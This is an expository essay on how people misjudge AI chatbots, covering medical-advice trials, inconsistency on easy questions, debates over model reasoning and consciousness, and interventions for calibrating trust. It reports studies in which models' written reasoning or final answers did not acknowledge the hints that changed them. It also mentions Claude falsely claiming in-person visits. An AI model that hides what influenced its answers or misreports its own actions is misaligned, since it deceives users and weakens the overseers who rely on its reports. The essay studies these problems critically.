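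The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that the first person had described the headache as the worst ever and said it had come on suddenly. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean told the newspaper. A person who doesn't know that a sudden onset is a warning sign has no reason to mention it.

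The second loss was larger. In at least half of the cases where the chatbot had named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers adopted most of their chatbot's answers, but they got only one answer per puzzle. The medical chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

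Many participants would have done better if they had relied more on the right suggestion, but they lacked the medical knowledge to recognise it, so the poor results come only partly from trusting chatbots too much. A few participants judged the chatbot by its manner, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's diagnosis, which is a sound idea.

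Ordinary tests were poor predictors of these results. Bean and colleagues gave the same models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, but fewer than 20% of the people who used it for the matching scenario succeeded. Developers sometimes test chatbots on simulated patients, so the researchers also had GPT-4o play the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people using the same chatbots. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

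A chatbot's value to patients depends on what people type and how they interpret the reply, so a developer can't measure it from existing records, the way a hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients' data. Bean and colleagues therefore want developers to test medical chatbots with real users before release, as drug companies test medicines.

### Newer models and better interfaces

The trial took place in 2024, and all three models are now out of date. Bean and colleagues think newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but they doubt that real users would benefit as much. The models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, so more medical knowledge could improve little. To help users more, a newer chatbot would have to ask better questions and give clearer answers.

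*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) makes a similar argument about current models. It accepts that the best ones now rival doctors on difficult diagnostic tasks, but argues that they deal poorly with patients who leave things out. The argument is plausible, but part of its evidence is the same trial of 2024 models, which doesn't establish how newer ones behave. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients that shows how much diagnosis depends on questioning the patient. In 66 of the 80 cases, doctors had already reached the diagnosis they finally accepted after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

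OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). In 52% of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which presents a test for medical chatbots, reports that ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that people could have treated at home. In borderline cases, its advice changed markedly, mostly towards less urgent care, if the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

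This test involved no real users, so it cannot show whether they would miss as much of the chatbot's knowledge as Bean's participants did. It does show that a newer product can fail even without a confused user. But the title of a 2026 paper on such tests, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suggests that the failure rate may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. If so, written tests can underrate a chatbot as well as overrate it.

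Better interfaces might help with both losses in the Oxford trial. A chatbot could ask about the onset of a headache before giving advice, so that patients would not need to know that it matters. It could also give one clear recommendation. *CARE-Bench* describes replies that combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, and suggests that the best response to a vague complaint may be a few specific questions with a brief safety warning. A reply that mentions every possibility is hard to mark wrong in a written test because it includes the right answer, but patients still have to work out which possibility applies to them.

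Users may want to make the final decision themselves. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude from interviews with laypeople that people let the technology gather and analyze much of the information but still combine it and decide for themselves. If most patients do this, even an excellent chatbot will improve their decisions only as far as they understand its reasons.

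A larger trial finished in July 2025. According to the registry entry on Syfrah (2025), it planned to enrol 6,360 people in China and gave each person one of 48 written cases. Participants answered first without help, then again after using either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. This lets the researchers see whether the tool improved or worsened a person's answer, which the Oxford trial could not do. The entry contains no results, but it states that the researchers excluded people who spent less than six minutes with the chatbot or less than three with the search engine. The stricter limit for the chatbot could make it look more helpful than it is, since hasty users are probably among those who benefit least from it.

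### Easy questions, asked more than once

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail on easy questions, but they fail more often than people would expect from their achievements. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

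The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted how many families each model solved consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, and the same five models averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

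Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right with probability r each time, and its errors are independent, then:

chance of n right answers in a row = rⁿ

If a model gets 97% of answers right (r = 0.97), the chance of four right answers in a row is about 89%, and the chance of 100 in a row is about 5%. A 3% error rate hardly matters to a person who asks about one picture, but a shop that uses the model to count stock in 10,000 photographs would get about 300 wrong counts.

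The weaker models are much less consistent. All the models could solve nearly every family at least once, but the least consistent one solved only 19% of the families reliably. People who read about the best model's results and then use a cheaper or faster model may trust it more than they should.

These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries, so it excludes the many easy questions that those models never missed. Scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another recent test of visual perception, no model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. Users can't infer from either figure how often a chatbot will miscount the things in their own photographs.

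### Why a hard question is a poor test of an easy one

A person who can do multivariable calculus can almost certainly do single-variable calculus, because the harder subject uses the methods of the easier one and is taught after it. An employer who has seen proof of the first therefore doesn't need to test the second. Developers train a model on many kinds of examples at once, and it doesn't have to master what people find easy before it learns what they find hard. Kelly and colleagues use a common name for the result, the "jagged frontier", meaning that the boundary of what a model can do includes some very difficult tasks and excludes some trivial ones.

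The things that make a task hard for people may also not make it hard for a model. A medical licensing exam is hard largely because candidates have to remember so much, and LLMs have absorbed far more medical text than any student could read. Noticing that a patient has not mentioned when a headache began takes much less knowledge, but the models in the Oxford trial did poorly in conversations with patients.

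In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. A likely explanation is that a model turns a picture into numbers before it starts to compose an answer. If those numbers do not capture the steam above one of the mugs, the model will miscount the steaming mugs however long it reasons.

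Success on hard questions is still some evidence of quality, since the models that do best on difficult benchmarks also tend to do well on easy ones. But it is weak evidence of any particular skill. In *HumanSightBench*, even models with better overall scores were poor at counting, and GPT-6 Astra was worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colours.

Users can't simply learn which easy questions to avoid, because a model's errors change with the way people ask. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 models answered 2,365 easy school science questions in 32 versions, which differed in wording, the order of the possible answers and the number of worked examples that came first. For every model, the results from a single version were a poor guide to which questions the model tended to get wrong. Their reliability was at most 0.65, on a scale where 1 would mean that the other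 versions added no information. Averaging over all 32 versions gave reliable results for every model that did better than guessing, but ordinary users don't ask the same question that many times.

Asking a chatbot what it is good at does not help much either. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), researchers showed models examples of different kinds of visual question and asked how many of 100 new ones they would get right. When two kinds were compared, the models predicted a lower score for the one they actually found harder in only 52% of pairs, which is about chance. With other examples, the figure rose to between 58% and 68%. Predictions based on the other models' average results identified the harder kind in 94% of pairs. So someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can count the mugs in a photograph will learn more from other chatbots' results at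 counting than from the chatbot's own estimate.

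## Crediting a model with reasoning

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each user's remarks for keywords and swapped the pronouns, so a complaint about "my boyfriend" came back as a sentence about "your boyfriend". Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Anyone who thought the program understood them was wrong, as Weizenbaum could prove by showing them its script.

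"It doesn't really reason" was also a fair thing to tell anyone who expected the object recogniser on their phone to read labels. It is a much poorer correction for today's chatbots, partly because people who say that a model reasons may mean any of four things:

- It reaches its answers by inference in several steps.
- It does so as a person would.
- The steps it displays are the ones that produced the answer.
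- It understands what it writes, or is even conscious.

These claims need different evidence, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the next.

### Inference in several steps

Inferring in several steps means deriving something from what is given, then using the result to derive something further. ELIZA and the object recogniser, which turned one picture into one set of scores, did not do this, but the best current models do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks,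 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed it. Claude cannot have copied the proof from its training texts, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

Alpöge guided the approach, but he says in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he did so until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

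A better objection is that such discoveries come from trial and error rather than from the model. It has some force for the earlier systems that *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes. In FunSearch, an LLM proposes solutions to a mathematical problem and a separate program scores them. A similar system, AlphaEvolve, was tested on 67 problems, matching the best-known solutions to most of them and improving on several. The LLM would have achieved much less without the scoring. But mathematicians also try ideas and discard those that fail, and they still get credit for their discoveries.

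The proof doesn't show that every chatbot reasons well, or that Claude always does. *Humanity's First Exam* found that even the best models sometimes fail on close variants of an easy question they have just answered correctly. A useful correction therefore has to specify the model and the task.

### "Just autocomplete"

Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, considers "LLMs are just autocomplete" as much a misconception as "LLMs think like humans". He accepts that an LLM predicts the next piece of text, but he rejects the conclusion that a product built on one can do nothing more interesting.

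He asks people to make four distinctions. The first is between how developers trained a model and what the finished product does. The second is between the range of text a model could produce and the sample a user happens to see. The third is between what a model stores in its parameters, in the current conversation and in outside files. The fourth is between a model's competence at a task and agency, meaning beliefs and intentions of its own.

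On this account, people who say "just autocomplete" confuse how a model was trained with what the training produced. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, an LLM connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while LLMs without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44, although all of them, including GeneGPT, worked by predicting text. A sceptic can reply that the databases supplied the answers, which weakens the example. Mathematical discoveries support Lin better because there was no answer to look up.

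According to Lin, people who say that LLMs think like humans see competent work and mistakenly infer an agent behind it. Those who say that LLMs understand nothing infer a lack of competence from the lack of a body or a mind. Lin credits LLMs with "functional understanding", the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but not with understanding based on experience. He would ask which tasks a system performs reliably instead of whether it has a mind.

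The slogans also appear in rules. Two publishers of psychology journals, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, state that LLMs "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". That statement does not help an editor decide whether an AI-assisted analysis is sound.

Lin's paper argues a position without new data, so it cannot show how many people hold either view. It is also not quite consistent. Lin states flatly that these systems have no consciousness, citing his own earlier article, but his conclusion, which fits the evidence better, is that his framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or reason.

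### Reasoning as a person would

Many models now write out steps before their answer, and the text reads like somebody thinking aloud. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell how one sentence in this text leads to another. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve 15 school arithmetic problems. Then they removed one earlier sentence at a time, had the model write the next sentence again, and recorded whether its meaning changed.

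Eighty people with university degrees saw a sentence from this text along with four earlier sentences, and had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal had changed the later one. They were right 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only ten of the 25.

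In one problem, a man called James runs 60-metre sprints. The model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing an earlier sentence that restated the problem and gave the distance made no difference, although a reader would naturally trace the model's statement to it. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" led the model to write about what to find first instead.

The example also shows the limits of the test, since the model could still get the distance from the problem itself. Levy and colleagues measured effects on the next sentence, not on the answer, and they did not try the same test on a person's rough notes, which might be just as hard to follow. Still, people scored only 21% on Qwen-3's texts, which is below chance, so reading the texts as human thought seems to have misled them. Current models can also do advanced mathematics yet miscount coffee mugs, which suggests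 that they do not work as people do.

### Whether the displayed steps produced the answer

A model's written steps can influence its answer, because everything it has written becomes input for the next piece of text. But the calculation behind each piece also uses the prompt and whatever the model learned in training, and the written steps may leave out how these affected the answer. Researchers call the steps faithful if they accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

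Researchers usually test whether a model's written steps reflect how it reached its answer by planting a hint. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with an added remark, such as that an expert thinks the answer is B. If it switches to B, the remark probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should include the remark. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues found that such hints swayed models whose written steps never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the steps mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

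*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts both studies and extends the test to 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those that contained one. In these cases, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). A model's training and family predicted how often it acknowledged the hint better than its size did.

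In a simpler keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but they may leave it out simply because final answers are short and nobody asked about it. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn that the hint influenced it.

These percentages depend heavily on the method and the kind of hint, so no single figure can describe how faithful a model is. Young found that three automatic ways of judging the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. He also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

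A model that leaves a hint out of its written reasoning may still depend on the steps it does write. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a small model had answered correctly, put an error into one written step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of question | Model's normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the planted error |
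|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted errors differed between rows. Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations in the arithmetic, and inserted false statements or bad arguments elsewhere. Because of this difference, they also tested each kind of error on the other kind of task. Verbal errors led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the school arithmetic cases, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task. The difficulty of the task evidently mattered more than the type of error.

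Jia and Mu go too far in calling the written steps "decorative" on easy tasks. The model's recovery from the error shows that it did not depend on that one step, but it still had the question and the correct steps before the error to work from. A person who had miscopied a number might also correct it without mentioning it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step without planting anything:

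importance of a step = chance of reaching the final answer just after the step − chance just before it

They estimated each chance by having a small model finish the problem 50 times from that point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing. The second, similarly worded, led it to find a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, so its importance was 42 percentage points. Other LLMs trying to identify the important steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. They did not test people on this task.

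Du and colleagues also found that solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one important step, while solutions to easy ones often contained none. This agrees with the sabotage experiment, but it doesn't show that the model could solve the easy problems without writing out its working. If a model solves a problem every time by writing out its working, its chance of success is close to 100% from the start, so no step can raise it much, even if the model needs them all. Du and colleagues therefore claim more than they measured when they describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins".

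The steps a model displays are therefore some evidence of how it reached its answer, and probably better evidence on hard problems than on easy ones, but they are not a full record. Users of the leading commercial chatbots often see even less. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary of the reasoning text instead of the text itself.

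### How displayed reasoning affects the reader

People often know something that a model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people less likely to use that knowledge. They had 752 people play hiring managers, who studied ten past decisions and then decided whether to hire 40 invented candidates. A hidden formula determined the right answers from ratings of education, experience and personality fit, with the most weight on personality fit.

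For the first 20 candidates, participants saw only education and experience, the same information that the AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) had. For the other 20, they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. Each time, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision but did not learn during the task which ones were correct.

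One group saw the recommendation after a message that the AI was thinking. A second also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs, each with a different argument for the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
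| Gain in accuracy from the first half to the second | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used their extra information and followed the AI less once they had it. But those who saw reasoning followed the AI more than those who did not, and their accuracy improved less. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

The effect is real but small, since the gap between 18.2 and 15.0 points amounts to less than one decision in 20. Part of the gap may also come from the first half. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate there, because the AI was better than they were. Those groups then had less room to improve.

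The researchers also had a model condense Gemini's long original reasoning into three reasons for the decision, in the style of someone working it out on the spot. The instructions for the one-paragraph version required an unambiguous decision. Any doubts in the original would mostly have disappeared. The experiment is therefore a better guide to the tidy summaries in commercial chatbots than to raw reasoning text, which may persuade people less. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found DeepSeek-R1's raw text harder to interpret, and more tiring, than three more polished alternatives.

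Palod and colleagues tested the effect of showing people raw reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Participants who had finished school judged whether the model's answers to eight very hard exam problems were right. Half of the answers were. The paper's figures do not support its conclusion that the reasoning text increased false trust. Among people who saw the reasoning, 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 47.3% among people who saw only the answer. Those who saw the reasoning accepted more of the right answers (76% compared with 61%) and hardly more of the wrong ones (about 55% compared with 53%). With 25 people in each group, even that benefit is uncertain.

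The two experiments may not conflict. The exam participants had little knowledge to set aside, while the hiring managers had the most important of the three ratings. Neither experiment asked people whether they believed the displayed steps had produced the answer, so the arguments may have persuaded the hiring managers without giving them a false belief about where those arguments came from.

### Understanding and consciousness

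In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sought a lawyer to represent it. Few if any experts agreed, according to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026). Surveys since then have measured how many members of the public would agree.

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 US adults about ChatGPT. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two thirds of people think such tools have some degree of consciousness. But as Shevlin explains, that figure includes everyone who gave an answer above zero, from people who thought it barely possible that ChatGPT has experiences to any who were sure of it. People who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it, though the survey cannot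 show which came first.

Loakman and C. Lin (2026) found much more scepticism in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. They asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI whether AI systems are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness. About half of all respondents strongly rejected both ideas, though some in each group accepted them.

The two results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 5% counts as above zero in one survey and may well choose "disagree" in the other. The samples also differed. Loakman and Lin recruited mostly in Europe, through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of their public respondents worked in technology. Shevlin cites a third survey, of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

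People seem to judge whether a chatbot is conscious by its manner. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge. Developers can train a model to produce such signs, so the signs are weak evidence of consciousness.

People who believe that LLMs are conscious are not necessarily wrong. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* argues that calling LaMDA or any other LLM conscious is part of a wider habit of describing software in human terms. The book *AI and Consciousness* argues that nobody, including experts, can know whether such systems are conscious, and that consciousness in near-term AI may be impossible but is not obviously so. One leading theory holds that information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" makes it available throughout the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists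 who work on this theory, see close similarities between that workspace and a structure that Gurnee and colleagues found inside an LLM. They also stress key differences, including in the model's sense of self.

A person can think a chatbot is conscious without overtrusting it. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes believing that an LLM has experiences, such as emotions, from believing that it has intelligence, such as the ability to plan. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, the two kinds of belief were related differently to trust in the model's advice.

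### The case against mental terms, and the case for them

People who object to saying that a model "believes" or "wants" something often argue that the model is just a statistical algorithm. Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies that a system can have more than one correct description. For example, a scientist can describe how nerve cells in a person's skin respond to temperature, and it is still true that the person feels cold.

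He gives more weight to the argument that an LLM's statements about its feelings are very weak evidence that it has any. When a friend says she is tired, that is good evidence that she is, but an LLM learns from texts full of people describing their feelings, so it would produce similar sentences whether or not it had any. Some of the things LLMs say about themselves are plainly false. When Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, the model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie.

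Mental terms can also mislead people when something goes wrong. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rapp and colleagues on reactions to nonsensical output. Experienced users treated it as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord and found it uncanny.

The argument for describing models in mental terms is that it helps people predict what the models will do. Nobody can predict a chatbot's reply by going through its billions of parameters, but a user can often predict it quite well by thinking of the chatbot as an assistant that wants to help and believes what it has been told in the conversation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that our success in predicting people's behavior this way is a reason to think that beliefs and desires really exist, and the same argument could apply to models.

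Shanahan and colleagues more cautiously recommend treating the chatbot as a character in a play and predicting what the character would do without believing in it. Shevlin doubts that users can keep this up with companion apps, whose designers want them to forget that it is a performance. He also notes that a character in a play behaves consistently because an actor or author intends it to. If the chatbot has no such actor or author, something else has to explain why the predictions succeed. Patterns in human writing may be enough to explain a raw model that drifts from one voice to another, but he finds them a less satisfying explanation for an assistant that keeps the same aims while it searches the web and takes in new information. He suggests that such models may have beliefs in a limited sense and to varying degrees.

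How well mental terms work depends on what the user wants to predict. Saying that a chatbot mistakenly "thinks" a meeting is on Tuesday helps a user predict that it will book the room for the wrong day. It doesn't help them predict whether the same chatbot can read a photograph of a wall calendar. People in Vafa's survey used a model's performance in economics to predict how well it would do arithmetic, as they would with a person, and were wrong.

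## Training, tools and rules meant to prevent these mistakes

A user who knows that a chatbot can be good at economics and bad at arithmetic may still not check its sums. The people who had watched a chatbot fail four times in a row, and rated it as mostly wrong, still tended to adopt its fifth answer. A course, tool or law meant to prevent such mistakes may therefore change what people believe without changing what they do, though the reverse can also happen.

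### Choosing test cases before training

Yang and colleagues interviewed non-experts who stopped work once a percentage "looked good", then designed a method for building models called test-driven machine teaching. The user begins by choosing examples that the finished model must get right, such as job applications that a filter should accept or reject. If the user picked only applications to accept, the software would prompt the user for some to reject, because a model that accepts every application would pass a test without them. The software would then suggest features and learning algorithms. After training, it would show the model's answer for each chosen example and suggest changes, so that the user did not judge the model by a percentage alone.

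The design suits people who think of a model as something that turns inputs into outputs, but it has weaknesses. Yang and colleagues want the software to steer users towards a statistically representative set of cases. If a disease affects 1% of people, a representative set of 100 contains one ill person on average, far too few to estimate sensitivity. In this method, users also keep improving the model until it passes every test. This fits the model to those cases, so they would still need separate test data.

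Yang and colleagues did not test the design on anyone, and asked other researchers to evaluate it. In an experiment by Lee and Kahng, students wrote better prompts with software that suggested difficult test cases, which offers some indirect support for the design.

### Feedback on what the teacher meant

A person can teach a model something they didn't intend and think the teaching worked. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tested feedback designed to prevent this. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like sudoku, with pieces of different shapes, colours and sizes instead of digits. In each of up to 25 rounds, participants showed the robot three pieces and wrote a short note about what they wanted it to learn. The robot could not read the note and learned only from the pieces,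 so three blue ones taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes must differ.

One group of 50 received feedback on performance, which told them only whether the robot had learned anything. Another received feedback on their intentions, based on a score that compared the note with what the robot had learned:

mismatch = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned ÷ concepts learned)

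If a participant wanted to teach "large" but showed three small pieces, the performance feedback would be positive, because the robot had learned "small", but the intention feedback would be negative. A third group received neither kind of feedback.

The robot learned an average of 10.5 of 13 concepts from people who got feedback on their intentions, 9.5 from those who got feedback on performance and 8.9 from those who got neither. The difference between the first two averages is uncertain because it is barely significant in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would not be significant in the usual two-sided test. The intention feedback was also a graded score, while the performance feedback was only yes or no, so the extra detail may explain part of the difference.

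Richter and colleagues conclude that their feedback also improved people's understanding of the robot, but their questionnaire does not support this. People in the intention group gave an average answer of 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 5 when asked whether they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, slightly lower than the other groups. They seem to have taught the robot better without feeling that they understood it better.

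The formula is also flawed because it ignores anything the teacher intended but the robot failed to learn. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants the robot to learn about both shapes and colours, but it learns only about colours. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, but the formula gives 0, a perfect match. The robot is also a poor stand-in for a real model, since it learned each concept completely from a single demonstration, whereas the phone app for recognising spice jars needed many varied photos.

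### Lessons and warnings before the task

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan tested whether a short lesson helps people spot invented hotel reviews, a task Lai and Tan had used a year earlier. Some participants read guidelines, for example that invented reviews contain more superlatives and less about the room than genuine ones. Others practised on ten reviews in which the words that mattered most to a model were highlighted. "Chicago" counted as a sign of invention, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

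In the first of three experiments, each with 480 people, participants then judged 20 reviews without help. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time, while the model was right 86% of the time. People did better with any of the five versions of the tutorial than with none, but the difference was clear for only two. Of those who took a tutorial, 73.8% called it useful, but the most popular version, which about 90% found useful, was not one of the two that clearly helped.

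In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and most people also had help during the task. Accuracy rose to about 70% when colours marked the words that pointed to a genuine or an invented review. Also showing the model's prediction brought no clear further gain. Help during the task improved accuracy more than the tutorial had, perhaps because people could not remember the tutorial. In interviews with 16 students, all four who were asked to rely on guidelines alone said there were too many to memorise.

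These tutorials could not teach people when to distrust the model, because it classified all ten practice reviews correctly. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorials failed to establish proper trust in its predictions.

A warning about a model's weaknesses might work better. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested one with 418 UK adults, who rated an AI's predictions about 15 pictures of moles and skin cancers. Beforehand, some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident predictions, doubtful ones, or one of each. A final group saw one of each and was also warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction, even though the skin was the same.

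This warning changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with seeing no examples, but the effect was not consistent across measures. It had no clear effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as how trusting people were at the start.

In a study by Ventura and colleagues, the pictures people saw and the instructions they were given were about equally important in explaining how they rated an AI's performance. Each person was assigned one of five sets of pictures. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in ratings, and the instructions added 5.4 percentage points. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the pictures mattered more, but they measured how far the ratings were from the AI's actual performance, mostly on the assigned set. That distance can vary between sets even if people notice no difference in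 how well the AI does. If everyone rates the AI at 70 out of 100, they will look well informed where it is right 70% of the time and badly informed where it is right 50% of the time.

Ratings did not become more realistic over the 15 pictures either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. They also made no decisions based on the predictions, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning would have stopped anyone from following a wrong prediction.

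Quiz scores have the same limitation. After the two-hour tutorial by Cinca and colleagues, nearly everyone could explain why separate test data are useful, but the researchers did not measure whether people followed wrong output less often. To measure this, a trial of an AI literacy course should give trained and untrained people the same advice, some of it wrong, and count both the wrong answers they accept and the right answers they reject. If it counted only the wrong answers they accept, a course that taught people to distrust everything would look like a success.

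### Making people think before they see the advice

Hospitals use checklists and compulsory pauses to make doctors think before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar techniques, called cognitive forcing functions, on people receiving advice from an AI. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of cases and explained its suggested replacements.

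Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers found no clear difference between these three designs, so they combined the results. The study therefore does not show that deciding first is better than waiting.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a choice, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
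| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly changed behaviour, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. The designs also didn't noticeably raise overall accuracy, because people apparently made less use of good advice. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. If those figures held for other AIs, forcing would improve average accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 79% of the time. This is a rough estimate from rounded averages. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following a wrong answer did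 much more harm than missing a right one.

Buçinca and colleagues stress that people disliked the designs that worked best, but the average ratings show only a small effect. People found the forcing designs more complex, while the differences in trust and willingness to use them could be due to chance. Within the experiment, though, people who liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the design its users rate highest may therefore get one that helps them catch fewer errors.

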